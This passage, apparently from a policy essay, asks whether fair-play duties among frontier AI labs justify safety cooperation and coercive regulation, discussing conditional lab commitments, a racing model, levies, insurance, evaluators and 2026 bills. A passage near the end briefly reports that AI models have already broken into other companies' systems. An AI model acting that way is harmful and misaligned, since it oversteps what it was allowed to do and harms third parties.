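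It is harder to settle whether B must contribute extra to cover E's share. Finley imagines four friends who maintain a trench that supplies them with water. If one stops dredging, the others have to do his part, and Finley says the friend who stopped wrongfully imposes this extra work on them. It would be odd if fairness also required them to do it, whether for his sake or for one another's. The philosopher Liam Murphy has defended a similar limit on the duty to help others. In his view, that duty never requires more of a person than it would if everyone did their part.

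So B can fairly refuse to pay more than 25. But it would be foolish for the other four labs to abandon a programme worth 190 to them over a gap of 5 units they could easily cover. If the programme protects the public from a disaster, they may also have a duty to the public to cover the gap. They could pay and still have a complaint against E.

### Free riders, nervous cooperators and reluctant cooperators

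A lab that refuses to contribute may have a better motive than saving money. In his 1982 article *The Principle of Fairness and Free-Rider Problems*, Arneson distinguishes the free rider from two other kinds of people who do not contribute. His later work illustrates the difference with a village threatened by bandits. The farmers take turns as sentries, and all take up arms when one raises the alarm. The defence works well only if nearly everyone takes part.

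A free rider skips guard duty because the others will keep him safe whether or not he helps. A nervous cooperator would gladly stand guard but fears that too few neighbours will come when he raises the alarm. A reluctant cooperator expects the defence to work but refuses to stand guard for neighbours who skip their own turns. All three are absent from the sentry post, so an observer cannot tell them apart by their behaviour.

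If the nervous farmer's fear is reasonable, he does nothing unfair, because the village does not yet have a working scheme. The villagers could reassure him by signing an agreement that takes effect only when enough of them have joined, which economists call an assurance contract. Five labs could do the same by each putting 20 units in a fund that returns the money unless at least four of them pay. A nervous cooperator would then have no reason to refuse, but a free rider still would, because the other four might all pay without him.

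The reluctant farmer can fairly complain only about the neighbours who stay in bed. He still owes his turn to the farmers who stand guard, because they have done nothing to lose their claim on him. In the earlier five-lab example, if a second lab withdrew in protest at the first, its own result would rise from 12 to 24 while each remaining contributor's fell from 12 to 4. Because the second lab would double its gains, its protest would be hard to distinguish from free riding. The farmer's case improves as more neighbours shirk. If half the village sleeps, the scheme no longer shares its burdens reasonably well, and fair play binds people only to schemes that do.

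Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield gave an early account of this problem among AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They argued that competition could lead companies to invest less in safety than they would all prefer, and that responsible development is therefore partly a problem of collective action. They thought a company is more likely to cooperate if it trusts the others to do so and would lose little if they did not. It also helps if companies gain little by exploiting one another's caution, benefit a lot when they all cooperate, and all suffer when none does.

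The nervous cooperator lacks trust, while the reluctant cooperator mainly needs protection against loss. Of these changes, only reducing the advantage of exploiting others would do much to move a committed free rider. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared natural resources, reached compatible conclusions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she found that groups can solve such problems without a government when, among other things, they have reliable information, can talk to each other, and can monitor and punish members informally. AI companies can talk to each other, but monitoring would depend on measures such as embedded evaluators.

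### Company promises that depend on rivals

Several labs have made safety commitments that apply only if rivals take comparable measures. Anthropic's policy used to be closer to an unconditional promise. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability. The old text allowed the company to reconsider if other developers were not keeping similar commitments, but many readers took the promise as binding.

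Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), rewritten in February, now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic hopes to promote the industry-wide measures but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It fears that if it paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

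The table compares its current commitments with earlier statements in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (February 2025).

| Company | Situation | What the company said it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It has a clear lead with a highly capable model | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead |
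| Anthropic | All competitors with highly capable models have strong safeguards | Match or exceed their safeguards, delaying if necessary |
| Anthropic | A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| OpenAI | A competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | Perhaps adjust its own requirements |
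| Google DeepMind | Other organisations do not adopt similar protocols | Perhaps not adopt its own |

When Anthropic has a clear lead, no rival can exploit its delay, so it has no reason to make the delay depend on what rivals do. Its promise to match careful competitors is that of a reluctant cooperator. So is OpenAI's clause, though OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind seems closer to a nervous cooperator, because it reasoned that its measures would protect society only if other developers gave similar protection.

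Meta's February 2025 framework had a similar effect without mentioning what rivals promised. Its most serious category covered models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a rival had already released a model with the same capability, Meta's own model might not fall into that category.

Anthropic makes no firm promise about a close race with at least one careless rival, where a promise would matter most. Its commitment to match competitors applies only if it has strong evidence that all of those with highly capable models are careful. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations, but that leaves the decision to Anthropic. If every lab adopted the same terms, the least careful one would still set the pace, which is the outcome Anthropic wants to avoid.

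Anthropic (2026) defends the change by saying that it could maintain its existing safeguards alone but may be unable to meet the higher standards without help. It cites the research organisation RAND, which reported that one standard for protecting model weights from the most capable hackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic also found that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act.

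Another argument against an automatic pause is that it could make risk assessments less honest. If a company had to stop work after declaring a model dangerous while its rivals carried on, its staff would be under great pressure to find the model safe. This is a good reason to separate the risk assessment from the decision to pause, but it doesn't show that the company should go ahead once it has found a serious danger.

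The policy also covers what Anthropic calls marginal risk, the risk that its models add to what other companies' models already pose. The argument that a model adds little risk can be sound. If thousands of people can already download a model that explains how to make a certain poison, another model with the same flaw may add little danger. But five labs about to release dangerous models could all make this argument at once, each treating the other four releases as inevitable. A lab's duty not to endanger the public does not lapse because its rivals ignore theirs.

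Anthropic has put some limits on the argument. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the risk report needs explicit approval from Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. When Anthropic judges the industry's overall risk to be high, the report must also compare its safeguards with its competitors' and list what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. These rules make the argument harder to use casually, though Anthropic still decides whether it succeeds.

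On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause went further than the competitor clauses in Anthropic's policy clearly require. Two days later, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, in force since July, as the newest version of that policy. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the pause came amid growing criticism from AI safety advocates and that the company's shares jumped on the news. If investors reward a pause, a lab loses less by pausing alone than defenders of conditional promises assume.

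### What one lab's restraint achieves

A nervous cooperator might say that slowing down alone would achieve nothing. An economic model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) bears on this claim. Each of three labs chooses a share of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable, and keeps that share fixed while AI advances from automating the work of machine-learning engineers to surpassing human scientists in every field. A lab that reaches that point sooner is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

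Gan measures danger as hazard, the monthly rate of catastrophe, added up over the whole period. A racing lab will accept one more month of delay only if this lowers the total hazard by at least

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

where *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much an early finish improves a lab's chance of the prize, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's final value. The discount rate is multiplied by *N* because each lab counts only its own share of the hazard it creates. With three labs, a discount rate of 0.25%, *κ* at 0.075 and *π* at one half, the total is about 0.083. A rule that set the same pace for all the labs, chosen to maximise their joint value, would accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.0025. It could ignore the contest because some lab wins the prize however fast they all go.

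Gan takes the main starting figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. The best common rule would lengthen it to 69 months and cut the chance to 6%.

| | Share of computing spent on capability | Rivals' share | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three labs race | 50% | 50% | 75% |
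| One lab slows moderately | 10% | 46% | 68% |
| One lab nearly stops | 0.06% | 35% | 57% |
| All three slow moderately | 10% | 10% | 52% |
| All three nearly stop | 0.06% | 0.06% | 6% |

A lab that nearly stops on its own achieves 27% of the reduction that the same rule would achieve if it bound everyone, but that is still a substantial fall, from 75% to 57%.

The model gives more support to the reluctant cooperator. When one lab nearly stops, Gan's formulas imply that it finishes about four years after its rivals and that its chance of winning the prize falls from one in three to about 1%. Its expected payoff drops by about a fifth, even though a catastrophe becomes less likely. Each rival's payoff more than doubles as a result of this sacrifice, because the rival is both safer and more likely to win.

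If one lab restrains itself only moderately, however, cutting its share from 50% to 10%, it loses at most about 3% by the same formulas, while each rival gains about 40%. The rivals still benefit from a burden they do not share, but the burden is so small that the risk of exploitation is a weak excuse for refusing it.

These figures depend heavily on the starting assumptions. The 75% is a judgement from a scenario, and Gan chose the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at the assumed speed. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25% instead, a common rule would cut it to 3.8%, so the labs would gain less from the rule.

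The model also fixes safety effort at 5% of each lab's computing power. When Gan raises that share to 25% for every lab, the labs race faster, but the chance of catastrophe still falls from 75% to about 54%. A lab's safety effort could therefore matter a great deal, but the model cannot predict how much effort labs would choose to make. It also omits safety research that one lab publishes and others use, which is the clearest example of a shared safety good.

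Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to slow down would not hold, because each lab would gain by breaking it. He also does not expect the White House Accord to slow the race, since it sets no limit on speed. But the labs in his model choose their pace once and cannot react to what the others do later. The model therefore excludes conditional pledges, in which a lab slows down only as long as its rivals do and threatens to speed up again if they don't. It shows why unconditional pledges are fragile, but not that conditional ones would fail.

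### How to tell a conditional cooperator from a free rider

A lab can fairly make a contribution conditional on its rivals doing the same if they would otherwise waste or exploit it. A long pause can meet this condition, but most other contributions do not, because they help whatever rivals do. An incident report helps the labs that read it even if a careless rival publishes none, and a free test is useful however many labs contribute to it. A rival's recklessness therefore does not justify a lab in withholding its own test results.

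The response should also be proportionate. If a rival drops one safeguard against cyberattacks, a reluctant cooperator might stop delaying its own cyber tools but would have no reason to weaken its protection against biological weapons. It should restore what it dropped once the rival complies. Google DeepMind wrote only that adoption "may depend" on others, which gave little guidance on either point. OpenAI's promise to announce any adjustment was better, because rivals would at least know when OpenAI had stopped cooperating and could ask what would make it resume.

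Who decides whether the condition has been met also matters, because a lab that wants to stop contributing will easily find evidence that another lab is careless. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' safeguards would be more convincing if outside evaluators with access to several labs judged whether those safeguards were strong enough to trigger it.

A sincere conditional cooperator also tries to get others to cooperate. There is some evidence that Anthropic does this. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists a speed limit on self-improving AI among Amodei's proposed principles for legislation, which would bind Anthropic too. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI also wants to pace development.

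If both companies mean it, either could offer the other a specific limit that takes effect only when both have accepted it and outsiders can check that both are keeping it. Competition law might delay an agreement, but the companies could publish the terms they would accept and ask the government for permission. This offer would remove the nervous cooperator's fear of acting alone and protect the reluctant cooperator from being exploited by the other signatory. If a lab still refused without some other objection, such as a third rival close behind or a badly designed limit, its rivals could reasonably conclude that it had been a free rider all along.

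## Whether a duty of fair play could justify coercive regulation

If a lab refuses every reasonable offer to cooperate, its rivals can criticise it, stop sharing with it, or ask the government to make it contribute. Government action is the hardest of these to justify. A man who eats at his friends' dinner parties for years and never cooks for them behaves badly, but few people would think the police should intervene.

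Coercive regulation means rules, such as mandatory testing, levies, licences and bans, that are backed by legal penalties. A fair-play argument for such regulation has five steps: the non-contributing lab has a duty, the contributors have a matching right, someone may enforce that right, the state may be the enforcer, and the measure is proportionate.

### From a duty to a right

The duty of fair play covers fewer labs than a supporter of regulation might want. It applies most clearly to a lab that benefits from what others produce by following shared rules at some sacrifice. Much of the safety research that labs use came from universities or from rivals that gave it away, and the case for an industry-wide scheme is weak. An argument for regulation based only on fair play would therefore begin with a few labs and a few benefits.

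Hart held that people who have followed the rules have a right to similar submission from those who benefited. Only contributors hold this right, so a lab that signed an agreement and then did nothing cannot demand anything under it. Contributors can also waive the right, as a lender can forgive a debt. If a lab publishes a method in the hope that rivals will copy it, a government that charged the rivals for copying would be enforcing a claim the publisher never made.

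### Whether anyone may use force

Hart thought that having a right gives a person some justification for limiting another's freedom, and that force is especially fitting when it secures what someone has a right to. Nozick denied that having a right to something justifies using force to secure it. If you promise to help a friend move house and then stay in bed, you have wronged your friend, but your friend still may not force you to carry boxes. So even if Nozick had accepted a duty of fair play, he would have wanted a separate argument for enforcing it.

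Arneson allows force against free riders, but no more than it takes to make them do their share. This favours a modest fee over a ban. Under his condition about private rewards, a government that could get labs to share their test results by offering them a tax credit would have no duty of fair play to enforce.

Hart's later book *The Concept of Law* (1961) gives a better reason for enforcement. He argued that a legal system needs penalties mainly to guarantee that people who would obey willingly do not lose out to those who would not. This reasoning applies to a lab that would gladly delay a dangerous model but fears that a rival will use the delay to overtake it. A penalty for the rival protects the careful lab from losing out because it waited. This is a good answer to Nozick where contributors would otherwise have to stop contributing, but it gives little support to penalizing a lab whose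 free riding does not harm the others.

### The state's authority

Contributors could enforce their rights themselves, for example by expelling a lab from an information-sharing group. Justifying enforcement by a government takes a further argument. Tosi (2017), in *A Fair Play Account of Legitimate Political Authority*, argues that members of a scheme owe one another obedience to its rules, and that those rules can give some people power over others. Suppose neighbours share a well, and their rules let one of them assign emergency repairs. Whoever he picks has a duty to do the work, as long as he uses this power fairly.

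Tosi thinks a reasonably just state gets its authority in the same way. Its subjects benefit from one another's obedience to the law, so each owes the others obedience to the whole system of rules. That system includes the rules that let a legislature create new duties and officials enforce them.

The legal philosopher William Edmundson objects that under fair play an official's order has no force of its own. If the state sets a speed limit of 55 miles an hour and everyone drives at 65, Edmundson thinks fair play requires people to drive at 65, because that is the practice that solves the drivers' problem. Tosi (2017) replies in *The Possibility of a Fair Play Account of Legitimacy* that Edmundson considers one rule in isolation. On Tosi's account, drivers owe obedience to a legal system that gives certain officials the power to change the limit, so a new limit can bind them before anyone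 has benefited from it.

If Tosi is right, the scheme that gives a government authority over a lab is the state itself, not the labs' own agreements. A lab relies on courts to enforce its contracts and on police to protect its data centres, so it would owe obedience to a reasonable testing law even if it had never used a rival's research. Free riding on safety research would be one reason for a legislature to pass such a law, but the duty to obey it would come from the lab's reliance on the state.

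Simmons would object that few people accept the benefits of the state. His objection is weaker when applied to companies than to citizens. A company exists only because its founders chose to register it, and it goes to court or applies for patents when that suits it. These are readily available benefits, and the company has sought them out.

Tosi also notes that the law against murder is no great burden for most people, so a murderer who claims an exemption from it commits only a minor violation of fair play. To justify a harsh punishment, the state has to appeal to something else, such as what the murderer deserves or the good the punishment does. The same problem affects fines for AI companies. If a lab has avoided a fair share of $25 million, fair play could justify collecting the money with a penalty for late payment. It could not justify a $300 million fine, though the danger the lab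 created might.

### Juvshik's argument from incentives

In *AI exemplifies the ‘free rider’ problem*, the philosopher Juvshik argues for regulation more directly. He discusses the March 2023 open letter that asked labs to pause training their most powerful models for at least six months. The letter included no way to enforce a pause, so companies that ignored it could have got ahead of those that paused, and later shared in the benefits of safer AI. Juvshik compares this to a subway that everyone wants but nobody has to pay for. He argues that where trust and goodwill are not enough to stop free riding, regulation is often the only alternative, and that it must be enforceable. He would consider large fines, orders to shut down experiments and, in extreme cases, criminal charges.

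This is mainly an argument about what works. It would apply even if no lab had yet treated another unfairly, as in the case where all five labs follow their incentives and none contributes. That is an advantage, because a legislature doesn't need to prove that anyone is a free rider before it deals with a problem that free riding would cause. But showing that a rule would be effective does not show that a government may impose it, just as the existence of dinner guests who never cook would not justify a law requiring them to host.

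Juvshik calls AI itself a public good, which is doubtful, since companies can and do charge for access. His argument is stronger if the public good is careful development, which protects people whether or not they paid for it. The argument then depends a good deal on how dangerous AI is, which explains why his mention of criminal charges seems reasonable even though such charges would be absurd for most free riding.

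### Compulsory union fees

American courts have had to decide whether preventing free riding justifies making people pay. In many US workplaces, a union that wins a majority vote represents all the workers, including those who refuse to join. In *Abood v. Detroit Board of Education* (1977), the Supreme Court let public employers charge non-members a fee towards the cost of bargaining, though not towards the union's political campaigns. It did so partly because non-members would otherwise benefit from the bargaining without paying for it.

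Mark Janus, who worked on child support cases for the state of Illinois, objected to paying a union fee of $44.58 a month. He thought the union's demands were bad for a state in financial trouble. He compared himself to someone forced onto a ship for an unwanted voyage, rather than a free rider on a bus going where he wanted to go. In *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018), the Supreme Court agreed with him by five votes to four and overruled *Abood*.

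The Court decided the case on free speech grounds. When a union bargains with a government over pay and pensions, it takes a position on how to spend public money. The majority held that making Janus pay for this forced him to support speech he disagreed with. The First Amendment allows that only for a very strong reason, and the majority held that avoiding free riders was not strong enough. Justice Alito pointed out that many groups, such as those representing veterans or doctors, lobby for benefits that also go to non-members, and that the government could hardly make all the beneficiaries pay. This is close to Cullity's point about the elves, that a general duty to pay for unrequested services would be intolerable.

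Justice Kagan replied in dissent that the law required the union to represent non-members fairly, whereas an ordinary lobbying group has no such duty. Someone who is legally required to provide a service has a better claim to payment than someone who volunteers it. The majority answered that the union had accepted this duty in return for the valuable power to speak for everyone. Kagan's reasoning gives AI labs a weaker claim than the union, because no general rule requires a lab to share its safety research with rivals. If a law did require this, the labs that produced the most research would have a stronger case for compensation.

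*Janus* decides what the American Constitution allows when payment supports speech, not whether free riding is fair, and private employers can still agree to similar fees in states that permit them. But it shows that courts treat preventing free riding as an ordinary reason, which a basic liberty can outweigh. A philosopher who thinks fair play justifies coercion has to explain why it outweighs the particular freedom that a regulation restricts.

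### The nuclear industry's inspectors

An industry can sometimes pressure free riders without a new law for every standard. American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. It sends teams of experienced engineers to inspect each plant about every two years and grades what they find. Executives hear the grades in front of their peers. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of the organisation *Hostages of Each Other* because a bad accident at any plant could have ruined all the companies.

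Peer pressure did not always work on its own. The institute had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission found that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. The institute's president then wrote a severe letter to the owner's board, and the company's top executives soon left. The industry's insurer, which the plant owners own, also requires its members to belong to the institute and takes its assessments into account. A company that ignores the inspectors can therefore face higher premiums, and the regulator can close its plant.

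This is a better model for AI labs than a purely voluntary pact, but nuclear companies had advantages that labs lack. Most were local monopolies that could pass their costs on to customers, so they lost little by helping one another. AI labs compete for the same customers and staff. The institute also keeps its plant reports confidential, which makes managers more open with inspectors but means the public has to trust both. An AI version would be easier to defend if a regulator could read all the reports and publish the most serious findings.

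### A research levy

Fair play most directly supports a levy that makes labs pay towards shared research. Suppose a government charged each frontier lab 0.5% of its AI revenue and let it subtract what it had already spent on safety research that others could use. A lab with AI revenue of $10 billion would owe $50 million before deductions. It would pay nothing if it had already spent that much on open research, while a lab with the same revenue that had contributed nothing would pay the full amount. The government would spend the money on tests and research that every lab could use.

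A levy restricts a lab very little, because the lab can still build and release what it likes. It also addresses the complaint that only careful labs pay. Contributors would no longer have to pay the non-contributors' share, though the levy wouldn't repay them for past work. A small lab that gains little from the research could ask for a cap on what it owes, and it should get one under Taylor's version of the principle.

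American pesticide law contains something similar. For fifteen years after a company submits safety data, any rival that relies on the data to register a product must offer to help pay for producing it. If the companies cannot agree on a sum, an arbitrator sets one. This ties the payment to actual use, which should satisfy even Simmons. But the rule would be hard to copy for AI, because engineers absorb methods from hundreds of papers and no registration file records which ones they used.

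The money would have to fund research, not public relations. In *United States v. United Foods* (2001), the Supreme Court struck down a levy that made mushroom companies pay mainly for generic advertising. One company had objected because it wanted to tell customers that its own mushrooms were better. A lab that markets its models as the safest could similarly object to paying for advertisements that promote public trust in AI.

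### Compulsory insurance

Trout proposes that governments make the leading AI developers insure themselves against catastrophes. He reasons that a company cannot lose more than it owns. A lab with assets of $50 billion loses no more from an accident that does $500 billion of damage than from one that does $50 billion, so it has too little financial reason to prevent the larger one. Economists call such a company judgment-proof, since a court could not make it pay the full damages.

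Insurance could make this worse, because a company that has passed its losses on to an insurer has less reason to be careful. But an insurer that pays for accidents has reasons to prevent them. It can charge dangerous customers more, inspect them, refuse to cover them unless they follow certain practices, and pay for safety research. On Trout's account, insurance reduces harm only when these efforts outweigh the loss of caution.

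He therefore wants a narrow mandate. It would require only a few major developers to insure, and only against the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. It would encourage them to form a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual one that they own together, and would bar pure captives, insurers that a company sets up to insure only itself. An insurer for the whole group would benefit from research that prevented an accident at any member, so it would have a reason to fund work that no single lab finds profitable. Each lab would contribute through its premiums.

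Fair play supports only part of the premium. Suppose one lab pays $90 million a year because its models are risky, another pays $30 million, and $10 million of each premium goes to shared research. That $10 million contributes to a common good. The remaining $80 million and $20 million cover damage each lab might do to other people, so the reason for making labs pay them is the duty not to endanger the public.

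The proposal has practical weaknesses. Trout acknowledges that insurers in other industries have sometimes charged too little to win customers, or encouraged them to complete checklists instead of reducing risks. A single mutual insurer would avoid the competition for customers, but the labs it was supposed to discipline would own it. No insurer could pay claims after a disaster that destroys the economy. Insurance seems most useful for accidents that are too large for one lab to pay for but small enough for its insurer to survive.

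### Mandatory tests and incident reports

Both fair play and public safety support requiring labs to report incidents. Labs could no longer learn from their rivals' reports while hiding their own accidents, and the government would learn about dangers to the public. American courts have generally been more tolerant of laws that make companies disclose plain facts about their products than of laws that make people pay for opinions they reject.

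California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) already requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework, and can face fines of up to $1 million per violation. From 2027, the state will publish yearly summaries of the reports that do not identify companies. Rival labs will learn less from the reports than the regulator does, so the law is better suited to supervising labs than to sharing knowledge among them.

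SB 53 lets each large developer write most of its own safety framework. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI policy elsewhere. One important choice is how strictly to judge a vague framework, because a company that promises little can easily keep its promises.

The case for mandatory testing depends more on the danger of the models than the case for incident reporting does. Fair play could support mandatory testing among labs that rely on one another's tests or on a shared reputation. A lab that used nobody else's tests and sold only to customers who distrusted the industry might owe its rivals nothing, but a government would still have good reason to find out whether its model could help someone make a nerve agent.

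In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups asked Senate leaders to make independent audits mandatory and to let the government, not the companies, set safety standards. They based their request on the danger to the public and the companies' broken promises, and made no complaint on behalf of careful labs.

### Embedded evaluators

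A lab that agreed with its rivals to host embedded evaluators, then relied on the rivals' evaluators while turning its own away, would clearly be free riding. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, wants the law to require independent monitors at every company, which would remove any advantage of refusing them.

An evaluator with access to unreleased models and internal messages intrudes on a lab much more than a levy does. A lab might offer something else instead, such as its best tool for detecting deceptive models. Jiafeng Zhu argues that fair play leaves people this choice. In the well example, a neighbour who ignored an order to do repairs could install a more efficient pump, and the others would still have received their fair share. Tosi answers with the example of a passenger who skips the train fare but entertains the other riders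 with conversation. If everyone could contribute in whatever form they found convenient, the railway would probably fail.

Tosi's reply is convincing in the case of evaluators, because labs host them so that others can check what a lab says about itself, and a gift can't replace that. But the reply works only against a lab already subject to the rule. To place evaluators in a lab that never joined the scheme, a government would need to show that the lab's models might be dangerous, much as it justifies supervising a bank by the damage the bank's failure would do.

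### Release licences

A licensing requirement lets a government stop a lab from releasing a model. Fair play is a poor basis for this power, because a lab can use its rivals' tools to make its models safe and give nothing in return. If a regulator refused that lab a licence, it would keep a safe product from the public in order to make the lab contribute. Conversely, a lab that had contributed more than its share might build a model that nobody should release, and its past contributions would be no reason to approve it. Drug regulators similarly judge a medicine by its safety and effectiveness, not by how much research its maker has shared.

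Danger to the public is a much better ground for coercion than fair play. It also supports emergency orders, which several proposals in Congress include. A summary of the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes orders against models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could request a quick hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and could then appeal to the courts. Violations would carry fines of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations would be crimes. These penalties would be far too harsh for free riding, but not for knowingly releasing a model that might cause a catastrophe.

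### Speed limits

Limits on the pace of AI development are harder to classify. In Gan's model, all three labs gain from a common slowdown, yet each does better by racing. This has the structure of a fair play problem, because a lab that sped up while its rivals held back would take advantage of their restraint. Anthropic has begun to hold back in some ways. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that the company waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research aimed at improving future models, and that the company moved the training of its next model from November to January.

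One lab's restraint is not a cooperative scheme, however, and the present industry resembles Edmundson's road, where nearly everyone drives fast and fair play gives no driver a duty to slow down. Tosi would answer that a legitimate legislature can set a limit that binds people immediately. But the legislature needs a reason to set one, and the reason would probably be that fast development is dangerous. Once most labs were obeying the limit, a lab that broke it would also wrong the others by exploiting their restraint.

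A speed limit on AI development could do more damage than a levy if the government got it wrong, since it might delay useful medicines as well as dangerous models. It would be easier to justify if it applied to a specific risk, such as full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own abilities without human involvement. Amodei, who opposes stopping AI development altogether, proposes one limit to prevent this and another on how quickly abilities advance across the industry. The industry-wide limit is less clearly connected to a particular danger and would affect every lab whatever its safety record, so it needs stronger evidence that the overall pace is itself a threat.

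### Laws and proposals in December 2026

California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act are already in force. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate models, restrict or withdraw them from the market, and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

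Congress has not passed a comparable law. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a broader draft that, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, would have restricted state laws for three years. Members of both parties introduced the bill on 23 July, as announced in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill's referral to the House Energy and Commerce Committee that day. Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support.

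*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised FRONTIER bill with two newer ones: Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to 3 December, and the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. FRONTIER and MONITOR would rely on independent organisations to check the labs, while SAFE would place government evaluators inside them.

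| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Main measures | How far fair play could support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | Published safety frameworks, incident reports | Well for reports that help other labs |
| EU AI Act | In force, with fines since August | Tests, incident reports, power to restrict models | Partly for tests and reports, not for restrictions |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Proposed | Independent evaluation and power to block models, but no binding federal safety standards | Partly for evaluation |
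| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate | Approval before release | Hardly at all |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Embedded evaluators, safety standards, liability, limits on growth in abilities | Partly for evaluators, and for limits once most labs obey them |
| Amodei's principles | One executive's proposal | Risk assessments, mandatory tests, embedded evaluators, two kinds of speed limit | The same as for SAFE, with more support for incident reports |

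SAFE goes furthest. Hashim and colleagues report that it would let the government require companies to set and follow limits on the growth of their models' abilities and to maintain a specified level of human oversight. It would also hold developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start, which fits poorly with the bill's purpose of preventing fast-moving dangers.

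The research levy, which fair play supports best, is not among the main provisions that Hashim and colleagues describe in any of the three bills. The sponsors of SAFE appeal to danger instead. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) cites threats to public safety, infrastructure and national security, and quotes Rep. Sara Jacobs as saying, "No industry gets to police itself." This is a sensible choice of argument, because legislators can point to models that have already broken into other companies' systems, whereas to rely on fair play they would first have to prove that the labs had a fair scheme.

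Amodei gives much the same reason, though he uses the language of cooperation. In a passage that Stanton quotes, he argues that however careful most companies are, "the defection of one company" is enough to endanger everyone else. "Defection" is game theorists' term for failing to cooperate, but he describes the danger as falling on the public. He would let the government block a model's training, internal use or release, through a defined process that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions.

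Amodei's November principles are also relevant to a doubt about Anthropic's motives. In October, in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) criticised a leaked draft bill that the company had circulated to lawmakers. He judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release even harder to prevent. The November principles are far more demanding. The change is welcome, but it also gives us reason to judge a company by the bill it lobbies for when Congress is ready to vote.

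Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto federal AI regulation. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan is more hopeful that some Republicans will cooperate on safety.

### Labs outside the jurisdiction

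A law that binds only domestic labs may shift free riding to foreign ones. Juvshik warns that if the United States regulated AI research, China and Japan could continue their own programmes and benefit from American caution. He compares this to the Paris Agreement on climate change, under which some countries can cut their emissions while others benefit and keep polluting.

A government can still regulate foreign labs that sell in its market. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever it is based. Fair play supports this up to a point, since a foreign lab that sells in Europe uses European courts and benefits from the trust that European rules create. A country could also charge foreign AI services the same research levy as domestic ones. The EU already does something similar with its carbon charge on imports such as steel and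 cement, which keeps foreign producers from undercutting domestic ones that pay for their emissions.

This would not reach a lab that sells nothing in the country, or one that puts its model's weights online for anyone to download. Such a lab might owe the contributors something, at least on Klosko's view, but its own government would have to enforce the duty. Because the lab's models can still endanger people in other countries, those countries have a reason to negotiate and to strengthen their own defences.

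Amodei wants to combine regulation at home with pressure on China. According to Stanton, he would block exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment, stop Chinese companies from using foreign data centres remotely, and crack down on distillation. Whatever their merits as security policy, export controls do not enforce fair play. They would restrict Alibaba, which the Future of Life Institute credits with four safety publications since 2023, but not xAI, which has none. A Chinese lab would also remain restricted even if it did its share.

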